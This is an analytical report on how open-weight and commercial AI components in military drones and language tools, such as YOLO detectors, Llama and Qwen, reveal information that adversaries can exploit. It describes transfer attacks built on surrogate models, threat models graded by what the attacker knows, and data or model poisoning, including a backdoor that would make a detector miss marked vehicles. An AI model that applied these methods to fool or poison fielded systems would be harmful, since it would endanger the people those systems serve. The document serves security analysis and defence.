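# Commercial and open-source components as a source of adversary knowledge about military AI

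## The public components of military AI systems and what they reveal

Public components are trained models, datasets, code libraries and commercial services that anyone can download, buy or query. Developers of military AI use them because building a good vision or language model from scratch takes a great deal of data and computing power. But adversaries can get them too. An adversary who knows which model a drone or intelligence tool uses can run a copy privately, for as long as they like, and search for inputs that make it fail.

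Reuse is not new in defence. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that over 96 percent of civil and military codebases contain open-source software, and that Army smartphones and Navy warships run on relatives of Linux. But a flaw in an operating system is usually a mistake that somebody can correct, whereas a trained model's weaknesses come from how it learned and appear in many kinds of model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, treats the design of models that resist hostile inputs and stay accurate as an open problem.

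### A hypothetical drone, part by part

A small drone that flies over a road and follows military vehicles uses an object detector to pick them out in its camera's video. The detector is a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a label and a confidence score. The drone's developer might have started from YOLO26, the latest release in a widely used public family of detectors. Its maker, Ultralytics, publishes the code, training settings and trained models under either an open-source licence or a paid one. Each trained model is a file of weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. The smallest detector has about 2.4 million weights and the largest has 55.7 million. A model whose developer publishes its weights is an open-weight model, whether or not the training data is also public.

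The standard weights come from training on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object, including cars and trucks. COCO has no label for a tank or a missile launcher, so the drone's developer collects private images of such vehicles and trains the detector further on them, a step called fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning starts from a nearly complete copy of the pretrained model. A detector's pretrained backbone turns an image into numerical features such as edges and textures. Further layers combine those features, and a "head" turns them into boxes and labels. Ultralytics' *How to Fine-Tune YOLO on a Custom Dataset* gives an example of adapting a model from COCO's 80 classes to 5 new ones. The software carries over 696 of the smallest model's 708 blocks of weights. The other 12 do not fit because their size depends on the number of classes. Even in those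 blocks, the software copies the entries for any new class whose name matches a COCO class, so a developer who keeps the label "truck" also starts from COCO's weights for trucks.

The figure of 696 out of 708 describes the model before fine-tuning begins. By default, every layer then continues to learn, so all of the transferred weights may have changed by the end. A developer can also freeze the backbone so that training leaves it unchanged. Ultralytics suggests freezing most of it when the new dataset is small and resembles COCO, and leaving all layers free when the images are unlike COCO's. For aerial imagery, it suggests training with most of the backbone frozen, then unfreezing everything and training again. A drone developer who follows this guidance therefore ends up with weights that outsiders don't have, although they can download the weights that training started from.

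The system then discards any of the detector's boxes that score below a confidence threshold. Ultralytics' online demonstration sets the threshold at 0.25, but developers can choose any value, and their choice can determine whether an attack works. Camouflage that lowers a truck's score from 0.8 to 0.4 hides it from a drone with a threshold of 0.5, but not from one with a threshold of 0.25.

A detector handles each frame of video separately, and a tracker then predicts where each object should appear next and matches new boxes to old ones. The tracker's code is as public as the detector's. Ultralytics supplies a default tracker and lets the user swap in another by changing one argument. An outsider cannot see which values a particular system uses for the settings that Ultralytics lists, such as the score a detection needs to start a new track, the lower score that can be enough to recover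 an existing one, and the number of frames for which a lost track is kept.

These settings can undo an attack that looks nearly perfect on single images. In a 2022 RAND report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues considered a pattern that fools the detector in 99 percent of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still spot the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which they judged enough for clever software to follow it. Their calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated. This probably overstates the defender's chances, since consecutive frames look almost alike and a pattern that works in one is likely to work in the next.

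The last part is the processor, a commercial chip with a public data sheet. It also reveals a little about the model. On one Nvidia chip, the smallest YOLO26 detector takes 1.7 milliseconds per image and the largest takes 11.8, so a weak, battery-powered processor suggests one of the smaller versions.

The table describes the position of an outsider who knows that the drone uses YOLO26 but has no working drone to take apart.

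| Part | Can know exactly | Can guess | Cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector code | The whole public release | Which size of model | The developer's private changes |
| Published weights | Every number in the file | Which file the developer started from | The weights after fine-tuning |
| Pretraining dataset | The images and labels | Whether the developer added other public data | Little of importance |
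| Private fine-tuning images | Nothing | Vehicle types, camera angles, heights | The images, their number and their labels |
| Confidence threshold | The demonstration value | A plausible range | The value in the field |
| Tracker | The code of the standard trackers | Which one, with the default as first guess | The settings |
| Processor | The data sheet | The largest model it can run on live video | How the developer converted the model for it |

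Capturing a drone would change much of the last column. The final weights, the threshold and the tracker's settings have to be on board, and an adversary who gets past any encryption can read them. The private images can stay at the developer's office.

### From a copy of the part to an attack on the whole

What the adversary is looking for is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. In the simplest case the attacker adds a small disturbance δ to a digital image x and chooses the δ that does the most damage:

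maximise L(f<sub>θ′</sub>(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here f<sub>θ′</sub> is the fielded model with its fine-tuned weights θ′, L is its loss (a number that grows as the output gets worse), and ε caps the size of the disturbance δ. The formula comes from *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which set ε at 10/255, so that no colour value in the image could change by more than 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. People barely notice such a change. To find δ, an attacker computes which direction of change in each pixel increases the loss, takes a small step that way and repeats.

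That computation requires θ′, and the drone's attacker has only θ, the published weights. The attacker can instead run the computation on a surrogate model, which they own and use as a stand-in for the target. The surrogate may be the public model, either unchanged or fine-tuned on the attacker's own pictures of vehicles. If the resulting image also fools the target, the attack transfers, and the transfer success rate is the share of images that transfer. Transfer happens even between models that different people trained separately. A common ancestor should make it more likely, because the two models then compute many of the same features.

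An army cannot edit the pixels inside an enemy's camera, so on a real vehicle δ becomes paint or a printed patch, which must keep working as the distance, angle and light change.

Security researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows, and Vassilev and colleagues give the current definitions. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture (the layout of the network's layers) and the training settings. Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a very strong assumption but defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it queries and read the answers. A grey-box attacker is anyone in between, such as one who knows the architecture but not the weights, or one who has the weights but not the training data.

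The drone's adversary matches neither example. This attacker knows the architecture and lacks the final weights, yet holds the weights from which training began. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, built a notation for this situation. They describe a target model by four items:

M = (D, W, B, F),

where D is the dataset used for fine-tuning, W the final weights, B the public backbone with its own weights, and F the tuning recipe, meaning which layers the developer trained and how many new ones sit on top. White-box knowledge covers all four items and black-box knowledge none. Grey-box, in their usage, requires at least B. The drone's adversary has B, can guess at F from the manual, and can approximate D by photographing their own vehicles.

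Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interface that ordinary users have, and report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A drone in flight offers no such interface. People on the ground cannot show it a thousand variants of a truck and read the scores. At best, they can see whether it turns towards them. Unless they capture a drone, they have to rely on surrogate models, so a good surrogate is more useful against a weapon than against a website.

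Near-white-box knowledge is grey-box knowledge that includes the weights of the main component, so that attacks come close to white-box success. It is easy to establish whether an attacker has the weights, but how close the attacks come has to be tested, because this depends on the fine-tuning. Arakelyan and colleagues found that attacks came close to white-box success on image classifiers whose developers had trained only the last layers on top of a public backbone. When developers had retrained all the weights, attacks from fine-tuned surrogates became much weaker, although a simple attack computed on the backbone alone weakened less. By that measure, the drone is one of the harder targets, because all its layers were retrained on aerial images. The term "near-white-box" also does not cover the threshold, the tracker or the effect of a patch that the camera sees from far away.

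### Open weights, closed services, public data

The drone's detector is an open-weight model, the type of component most useful to an adversary. CSIS describes such models as ones that end users can inspect, modify and run themselves. An attacker can compute the exact effect of every pixel on the model's output and try a million variants overnight, without any vendor having a record of it. The publisher also cannot take the file back from people who already have it.

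Commercial models such as GPT-4 are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights and customers query the model over the internet. An adversary who buys an account can only query the model, which is called black-box access. The adversary's options then depend heavily on what the model returns, and Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks that use its confidence scores from those that use only its final answer, the more restrictive setting. The vendor can also log the queries, close a suspicious account, or replace the model and so spoil attacks that worked on the old one. But an adversary who can query the same service as the military user does not need a surrogate model, because the answers come from the target itself.

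Public datasets and training code reveal less than weights do. An adversary can use them to train a model that resembles the target, at its own expense, but the two models' weights will differ if their training started from different random points. Some military systems will combine all of these kinds of components, for example by using a public detector for the camera and a commercial language model for the reports.

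### Knowing a component and tampering with it

An adversary can study YOLO26 without altering it. An attacker may also tamper with public components, either by planting false examples in a public dataset (data poisoning) or by altering a model before the military developer downloads it (model poisoning). Such tampering could, for instance, make the detector miss any vehicle painted with a certain symbol. Vassilev and colleagues class both kinds of poisoning as training-stage attacks, which require control over the data or the model, whereas an adversarial example requires control only over the finished system's input.

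The two problems call for different precautions. A developer can guard against a doctored file by checking that the download is identical to the one Ultralytics published. That check does not protect against an adversary who only studies the component, because the adversary has the same genuine file.

### What the knowledge is worth

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much such knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small classifier to 73 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 small images, and attacked it under five assumptions about what the attacker knew. An attacker with an exact copy of the model cut its accuracy to 8 percent. One with the training data and the architecture, but not the weights, cut it to 10 percent. Accuracy fell to 15 percent when the attacker knew only the architecture, 16 percent when the attacker knew only the training data, and 18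 percent when the attacker knew neither.

On these figures, secrecy raises the classifier's accuracy under attack by ten percentage points, from 8 to 18 percent, but it is useless in the field at either level. However, the test favored the uninformed attacker. Zhang and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that anyone can train a close imitation of the target. The attacker could also alter every pixel, which no one can do to a vehicle on a road. And none of the five positions matches that of the drone's adversary, who has the pretrained weights from which the target was derived.

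The same report says that attacks that hide objects are hard to carry out in practice because of their "high knowledge requirements" and the difficulty of delivering them in the physical world. It recommends that the US Defense Department protect model weights and training data, but a note says that revealing such details gave the attacker only a minor advantage in the experiment and that the department should weigh this against the drawbacks of secrecy. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that, for an attacker who already has access to the network, an ordinary cyberattack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than a mathematical one.

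Public components reduce what an adversary needs to learn about a military AI system, but they do not make an attack easier to deliver. A high transfer rate between two models on a laboratory computer is therefore only partial evidence of how much knowing a component helps an adversary defeat the finished system. Measuring that advantage also requires a comparison with an adversary who lacks the component and must build a surrogate without it.

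## Documents and wreckage: which militaries use public components

Armies do not publish lists of the AI models in their weapons, so the public record of reuse consists of official documents, interviews with developers, captured hardware, academic papers and press reports. These sources vary greatly in reliability. A developer can name the model in a product but is also trying to sell it. Wreckage shows which electronics a weapon contained, but rarely which software ran on them. An academic paper may give a model's exact name, size and training data even if no army has ever used the model. The record is fullest for Ukraine and Russia, whose drones crash and are captured every day.

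### Ukraine

Most of the evidence comes from interviews. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It describes engineers who build autonomous functions from open-source computer vision software and existing models, particularly for expendable drones, where a low price often matters more than a customised design. Ukrainian companies also favour small models trained on small datasets, because such models run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly.

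At the time, AI-enhanced drones were a small part of Ukraine's drone fleet. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, when the country built nearly two million drones of all kinds. Those 10,000 equal about half a percent of that year's output, and they may not all have contained a public model.

CSIS describes ZIR, a kit that adds automatic target detection to almost any strike drone. The hardware is a computer and a camera in a module about the size of a bar of soap. The software detects infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks, and can lock on to them from a kilometre away. CSIS calls the software's model "pretrained" and says its training used open-source data, but does not name the model.

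Both terms may mean less than they suggest. A kit maker can call a model pretrained just because the customer does not have to train it, even if the maker did not start from a public backbone. "Open-source data" could mean a dataset that anyone can download, such as COCO, or footage that the company gathered from public channels. Elsewhere, the same report uses the term for material from social media. An adversary can download COCO but would have to guess which clips a company had collected. Odessa Journal describes a Ukrainian targeting system, possibly ZIR itself, with nearly the same list of targets, and reports that it was trained on "a specially created database". That description fits a private collection of public footage better than a standard dataset.

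ZIR's autopilot is easier to identify. It is ArduPilot, open-source software that steers an unmanned vehicle along planned waypoints and reports its status during the trip. An operator can upload a mission in advance, and the drone can then search a set area without a radio link. Where there is no satellite signal, the drone navigates optically. ZIR tested this on a three-mile flight that returned to its starting point without GPS. CSIS presents these functions as work towards a drone that flies, finds targets and attacks by itself, so the ArduPilot functions may not be in every kit at the front. An adversary who studied ArduPilot's code would learn how a drone follows a route, but not how it recognises a tank.

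The firmest evidence of a YOLO model in Ukrainian combat drones concerns two companies run by Yaroslav Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law and Odd Systems. A New York Times profile, *He Made a Gadget to Amuse Pets* (2026), reports that pilots of Odd Systems drones use "a targeting approach called YOLO". The image-recognition software looks for military vehicles, artillery pieces or soldiers, and works with an autopilot program that carries out the attack. The trade site DroneXL (2026), summarizing the profile, adds that the YOLO framework is open-source and that more than 50 Ukrainian units use The Fourth Law's systems. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (October 2026) also reports that dozens of units fly the companies' autonomous drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1.

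These are press reports, but the reporters had access to the developer and the product is in wide use, so a fielded Ukrainian drone likely runs some member of the YOLO family. Neither the Times nor DroneXL gives a version or size, and several groups have released detectors under that name over the past decade, with different architectures and different published weights. "A targeting approach called YOLO" would also fit a network that the company trained from scratch on its own images. An adversary with only this information would have to build surrogates from several candidates and hope that an attack on one of them transferred.

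In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, defence reporter Kollen Post writes that the software behind much of Ukraine's visual AI is "heavy on open sourcing" and gives YOLOv8, a version of the YOLO object-detection model, as an example. But Post does not attribute the statement to anyone or connect YOLOv8 to a particular drone.

Root-Nation's *How 19-Year-Old Ukrainian Is Developing Computer Vision System for FPV Drones* gives full details of how Voron, a detector that had not yet flown, uses YOLOv8. Its self-taught developer, Oleksandr Shynkarenko, trained the small and medium sizes of YOLOv8 on a free Google cloud service. The medium one learned five classes, including armoured vehicles and drones, from 13,890 images in a little over seven hours. It scored 0.794 on mean average precision, a standard measure that accounts for both missed objects and false alarms. But Shynkarenko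 had tested Voron only on recorded video and had not connected it to a drone's controls. The site published the article through a support programme for start-ups and disclaims responsibility for its facts. An outsider could download Voron's probable starting weights in a minute, but could not be confident of choosing the right ones for the drones at the front.

Academic papers have the same drawback. *Exploring Neural Network Methods for Software of Military Object Detection*, by Bychkov, Merkulova and colleagues at a university in Kyiv, compared YOLO with two other public detectors, Faster R-CNN and SSD, on drone video. On the Russian side, Vychegzhanin, Tatarinova and Myshkin (2026), one of whom works at a computing research institute in Kirov, compared YOLO models and ways of fine-tuning them to spot drones in real time. Researchers in both countries evidently treat public detectors as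 a natural starting point, but neither paper is evidence that a weapon contains one.

Some drones advertised as AI-guided may have no detector. Most Ukrainian attack drones with AI use it for "last-mile targeting", in which the pilot clicks on an object and the drone keeps flying towards it after losing the radio link. The Kyiv Independent describes this as fairly simple machine vision, like the focus tracking in a good consumer camera. A basic tracker follows a patch of pixels and has no category for tanks. Azhnyuk told the newspaper that The Fourth Law's software can also continue to recognise a target that passes through shadows or trees. But Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, suspected that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. If so, developer interviews probably overstate how many drones contain a neural network. They may also understate how many of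 those networks began as free downloads, since companies have little reason to advertise that.

Ukraine also uses finished commercial products. The American manufacturer Skydio told CSIS that the target recognition in its X10D reconnaissance drone grew out of software that tracked athletes for owners of its consumer drones. Skydio has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine. It develops its own AI models, so an adversary cannot simply download them. However, the X10D is designed mainly for commercial and public-safety customers. If Skydio's civilian drones use the same detector, an adversary could buy one and test camouflage against it without capturing a military drone.

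### Russian electronics

Ukraine's Defence Intelligence maintains War & Sanctions, a public database of foreign parts from Russian weapons. In January 2026 it listed more than 5,350 electronic components. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) identified 705 drone components in the database that could support onboard AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory units and 38 percent of the sensors. Overall, they made more than half of the 705 components, while Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the total.

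This is good evidence of where the parts came from but weak evidence that the drones use AI. Bondar included every processor that could in theory support AI functions, but many of these chips also do ordinary work such as controlling motors. A component count also cannot show how many drones of each type carry a given part. Bondar writes that the parts alone do not confirm that a drone operates autonomously.

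A few of the 705 are more informative. Nvidia's Jetson modules are small computers built around a graphics processor, which is well suited to running neural networks in real time. The database lists Jetson Orin developer kits from a Shahed-136 attack drone and a V2U, and an older Jetson TX2 from a ZALA 421-16E. An engineer who accepts a Jetson's price, weight and power consumption probably intends to run a neural network on it. But Nvidia sells these modules for general use, and they can run a public detector as easily as one that a state institute designed in secret.

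### The V2U

The V2U is a small Russian strike drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres. By June 2025, Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes Ukraine's Defence Intelligence as saying that its key feature is that it can search for and select targets autonomously. The agency identified the drone's computer as a Chinese Leetop A203 with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. Bondar also identifies the Orin module, but says it is on a Leetop A603 board. The design may have changed between batches, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

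The best evidence for the V2U's autonomy is that the drones Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of outside communication. Those intercepted in June and July contained LTE modems, which connect to mobile phone networks and could have linked the drone to an operator. Without such a link, an operator cannot choose a target during flight, so either onboard software must choose it or the drone must follow a plan loaded before take-off. Bondar concludes that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous system.

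The Jetson's role in flight is less clear. Calibre Defence points out that the computer and camera could navigate by comparing the ground below with images loaded before take-off. They could also find and engage targets, but only if the developers had trained the models well. Analysts cannot tell from the hardware alone how the V2U divides its computing power between these tasks.

The evidence for the model itself is thinner. Bondar writes that the V2U "reportedly" runs a trained YOLOv5 network, an earlier Ultralytics detector, but does not say who established this. Bondar also writes that the network recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". However, a standard YOLOv5 does classify objects, and it cannot detect motion because it processes each frame separately. Either the V2U combines the detector with other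 software, or part of the account is wrong. Bondar also mentions an analysis of software recovered from the drone, which suggested that courier versions were under development. The YOLOv5 claim may come from that analysis.

If the claim is right, the public knows which model family the V2U's detector belongs to, but not its size, training images or final weights. Ukraine may know far more, because it can try to copy the fielded model from a captured drone. If that works, Ukraine has little need to know which public file the model came from. For an army that regularly captures enemy drones, identifying the component matters most before the first usable capture and after each update.

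The cheaper Molniya drone may be adopting a design like the V2U's. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Molniya that struck a Ukrainian facility had no visible control antenna and contained only a camera and a computer, an arrangement previously found only on the V2U. Observers speculated that the computer was another Jetson Orin. According to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*, no independent laboratory has publicly confirmed the chip's identity.

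Ordinary Molniyas use much simpler software. The operator locks on to a target, and machine vision then steers the drone towards a moving object that stands out from its background. According to Bondar, the system does not classify the target. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the better-known Lancets. Much of the AI that Russia uses most may therefore have no object detector for an adversary to imitate, although an adversary might still confuse it in other ways.

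### Russia's own vision software

The Lancet's manufacturer, ZALA Aero, also sells drones for inspecting pipelines and detecting fires. A Lancet operator told an interviewer about an auxiliary AI feature called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, the image-analysis software in ZALA's civilian drones, and infers that the military and civilian products use the same software. This is plausible for a company that serves both markets, but the link rests largely on the similarity of the two names. How much the AI does is also in doubt. After ZALA publicised a Lancet strike on a Ukrainian naval drone, Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

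IRRA would count as a public component only if an adversary could buy or query it. Ukraine can hardly order a drone from ZALA, although a third party that had one might let Ukrainian engineers examine it. Civilian reuse within one company reveals much less to an adversary than a free download does.

Russian developers also have a state-backed alternative to Western toolkits. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes Platform-GNS, software for preparing data and for training, testing and deploying neural networks. Russian defence enterprises, military organisations and educational institutions receive it free under a special licence. One version, Avtomat, specialises in recognising ground targets from the air and can save its models in ONNX, a common format that lets them run on many kinds of hardware. A neural network in a captured Russian drone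 could therefore have come from Platform-GNS rather than from Ultralytics. CSIS does not say whether networks trained with Platform-GNS start from public weights.

Another Russian product, Mushtra-E from the drone maker Kronshtadt, would automatically retrain recognition models after delivery, using imagery from the user's own drones. It comes in versions for permanent airbases, units in the field and air force headquarters. A detector retrained often enough could end up with weights quite unlike those of the public model it was built from, and two units might end up with different weights. But the product description doesn't prove that any unit retrains its models this way, and Bondar uses Kronshtadt as a cautionary example of a company whose ambitious announcements did not become working capabilities.

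Russia has data it could use to retrain AI models. In 2025 its Ministry of Defence began building a database of drone video, flight data and strike results, partly to train AI models. The evidence includes a ministry video of the defence minister inspecting the system. CSIS considers the video most likely propaganda but still informative about what the military is working on.

### Russian language models

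The claims about language models go further than the evidence for them. The summary of CSIS's command-and-control report states that Russian developers adapt Mistral, Qwen, LLaMA and YOLO for military use. Mistral (from a French company), Qwen (from Alibaba) and LLaMA (from Meta) are families of language models that each include models with published weights. Bondar makes a similar statement and adds DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name.

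The body of the command-and-control report supports a narrower conclusion, because its evidence on language models comes largely from the civilian job market. By mid-2025, large Russian companies tended to use the domestic GigaChat or YandexGPT, while start-ups and research groups chose open-weight models. More than a third of AI vacancies mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search tool finds documents and a language model answers from them. CSIS predicts from this that the military "will likely pull from the same civilian stack".

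That forecast is reasonable, but the same report gives reasons for caution about the present. Russian specialists rated their military's language technology at levels 1 to 3 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning early research. They rated computer vision at 6 to 9, which ranges from prototypes under test to systems in use. No certified military-grade language tool was in operational use, and there was no public evidence of formal partnerships between Russia's large technology companies and the defence ministry. Volunteers working informally could still have put a Llama or Qwen model on an officer's laptop, since anyone can download one without permission.

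Russia's national AI strategy, updated in 2024, emphasises practical applications over competition at the frontier, and Bondar reads this as a plan to build on foreign algorithms and models. In November 2025, however, Vladimir Putin insisted that defence and the security services must use only domestically developed AI. It is unclear whether a Russian model fine-tuned from Qwen would satisfy that demand, and its developers would have a reason not to mention its origin.

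A documented case that does not involve AI shows how dependence on a public product can hurt an army. Russian troops widely used AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, to mark targets and artillery positions. In early 2025, a doctored version circulated through unofficial channels and secretly sent out users' locations, contacts and files. Whoever made it needed to know only that soldiers used the app and would install an unofficial copy, and did not need access to any Russian military system. Tampering with an app differs from privately studying a genuine model, but in both cases the attacker benefits from knowing which product the other side has chosen.

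### China

The best-known Chinese case is also a language model, called ChatBIT. Reuters reported in November 2024 on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, who had built it from Meta's Llama-2-13B, an open-weight model with 13 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 military dialogues to answer questions and help process intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had little ability to enforce the ban.

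ChatBIT is an unusually clear case because its developers named their exact base model, Llama 2. An American analyst can download the same weights and fine-tune them on military dialogues. But the developers did not say whether the army had put ChatBIT into service. Llama 2 was also no longer Meta's latest model when the paper appeared, so any attack developed on it might have little relevance to what Chinese units use today.

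Chinese developers have since gained strong open-weight models from domestic companies. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding about a dozen tenders from that year in which army bodies referred to DeepSeek and one that referred to Qwen. A tender is an official document that shows intent to buy more directly than a research paper can, but it does not show what the supplier delivered, how anyone modified it or whether soldiers used it.

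The brand name may not identify the backbone. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also published smaller versions made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's output. A Chinese military server that runs "DeepSeek" could therefore contain a Qwen or Llama backbone. The smaller versions fit on modest hardware, so the ambiguity is greatest for vehicles and portable equipment.

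### The United States

Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery, began in 2017. Google worked on it at first, and said in 2018 that it was providing open-source software from TensorFlow, its machine-learning library, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. Because this statement came from the supplier, it is strong evidence that Maven used public code early on, but it does not show which weights the developers started from or what training on military images added. Public accounts of the later programme tend to name contractors, above all Palantir, whose Maven Smart System displays the results to commanders, and give much less detail about the detectors that produce those results. The models have since been through years of retraining and changes of contractor, so Google's statement is a poor guide to those in use now.

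The Pentagon is more open about its chatbots. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a site where its personnel can use commercial language models, beginning with a government version of Google's Gemini. An adversary can learn the vendor from the official announcement and query the public version of Gemini, a closed model, through an ordinary account. The military version may have different instructions, filters and updates, so an input that misleads the public version might not work on it.

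American contractors use open-weight models. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes how the company EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a language model whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025, on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The company designed the resulting assistant to run on local hardware without an internet connection. In the company's own tests of subjects such as combat arms and cyber operations, the assistant matched or beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 in most comparisons.

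The paper identifies the exact public backbone (B in the notation of Arakelyan and colleagues) and describes the kind of material in the fine-tuning dataset (D). An adversary could collect similar documents and train a fair surrogate. However, the paper is a contractor's account of its own product and does not prove that soldiers depend on it. WIRED reported in November 2025 that the Army and Air Force were going to test EdgeRunner's model, and that some other military contractors found OpenAI's open-weight models less capable than competing ones for their purposes. Contractors may also switch open-weight models without announcing it, in which case an adversary who prepared attacks on gpt-oss would be studying the wrong model.

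## Identifying and rebuilding a model from public material

Even when no document names the model in a rival's weapon, an outsider may find enough public material to build a stand-in for it. The fullest published example began in August 2023, when researchers at the University of California's Berkeley Risk and Security Lab came across a set of labelled warship images on Roboflow, a site where people share images and train models on them.

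### The Zhousidun dataset

The dataset's name, Zhousidun, means "Zeus's Shield" and is a Chinese nickname for Aegis, the US Navy's air and missile defence system. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, describe its 608 images, which mostly show American Arleigh Burke-class destroyers and include some allied destroyers and frigates. Boxes drawn on the images mark the radars on both sides of each ship's superstructure and the missile launchers near the bow and stern.

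Academic ship detectors usually draw one box around the whole ship. Gupta and colleagues suggest two reasons for labelling parts, such as the radar, instead. A weapon could aim at the radar itself, or a detector could use it to recognise a destroyer, since whole-ship detectors often confuse ship types.

None of the images was secret. Some carried news outlets' watermarks, and the team traced most of the photographs taken at an angle to media and military sources. The satellite views were low-quality screenshots from Google Earth.

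The only clue to the dataset's origin was the name of the account that posted it, "shanghaitech-faxfj", which points to ShanghaiTech University. The Berkeley team thinks its publication was probably an accident, but says its purpose is unknown. Its maker could have been a university researcher testing new tools, a navy computer scientist, or an undergraduate hoping to impress defence employers. There is no evidence that the Chinese military ever trained a model on it.

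To estimate what such a model could do, the team trained YOLOv8-large, one of the bigger public detectors from Ultralytics, on 557 of the images and tested it on the other 51. They also built a computer-generated scene of an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer on a moderate sea and rendered it from points on a half-dome around the ship, to imitate the views from a small drone or a satellite. They used these renderings only for testing.

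The team scored the detector by its mean average precision at 0.50 overlap. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area that the two boxes cover, is at least 0.50. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side scores exactly 0.50. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision p against recall r:

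AP = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> p(r) dr.

The mean of this value over all the kinds of object is the final score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Test images | Mean average precision | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own 51 test images | 0.926 | – | – |
| Synthetic destroyer, all angles | 0.411 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Synthetic destroyer, oblique angles | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic destroyer, near overhead | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

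Across all the synthetic views, the detector missed three out of four radars and launchers, but 85 percent of the boxes it drew were correct. From near overhead, it missed four out of five, and only about 20 percent of its boxes were correct.

The score of 0.926 is probably too high, because the test images came from the same web searches as the training images and the team reported the highest score from any point in the training run. The synthetic scores may be too low, because a rendered ship differs from a photographed one in more than its angle. A detector trained on photographs might do better on real drone footage than on these renderings.

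The Berkeley team thought it unlikely that any military would field a detector this weak. But they considered it a strong starting point given the small number of web images used, and expected that adding a few real images from drones and using better training methods could make it powerful.

### Is data the only secret left?

The team chose YOLOv8 because it reasoned that a state is unlikely to have better models than the public ones, since AI researchers publish new methods and code almost immediately. If universities, companies and governments all use the same code, their systems differ mainly in their training data and in how they collect data and test models. Gupta and colleagues add that even companies that publish a model's weights rarely publish its training data.

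The argument is plausible for small drones, which need a detector that is fast and uses little memory. In its review of 76 papers on ship detection and related work, the team also found that convolutional networks, which include YOLOv8, dominate the field. Several of the papers came from Chinese military institutions, including the National University of Defense Technology.

A state with nothing better than public models can still choose among many of them. The Berkeley team notes that vision transformers, a newer type of network, beat detectors such as YOLO by at least 17 percent in mean average precision on almost all popular benchmarks. It chose YOLO partly because transformers are harder to train and poorly suited to small drones. A navy that analyses satellite images on a large server does not need a model suited to small drones.

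Knowing which public architecture a rival used matters more for an attack than for an estimate of military strength. An analyst can estimate roughly how well the rival spots destroyers with any detector of similar quality. Fooling the rival's detector takes a surrogate that makes the same mistakes, and a model with a different public architecture may not make them.

The experiment also cannot show that data matters more than architecture, because the team did not train several detectors on the same images, only one. The detector's low scores on overhead images suggest that a few hundred web images prepared it poorly for satellite views.

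The argument was too broad for language models even in 2024, because an army could contract to use a closed model, which outsiders could not download.

In the notation of Arakelyan and colleagues, the method recovers part of D, the fine-tuning data. The outsider learns which objects someone thought worth labelling, which ships they had pictures of and how good those pictures were. The final weights, W, come from the outsider's own training run and will differ from the rival's. The outsider has to assume B, the public backbone, and F, the tuning recipe, and also that the rival trained a model at all and did not add private images. Private images could make the largest difference, since the Berkeley team expected a small number of them to turn a weak detector into a strong one.

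### The paper trail

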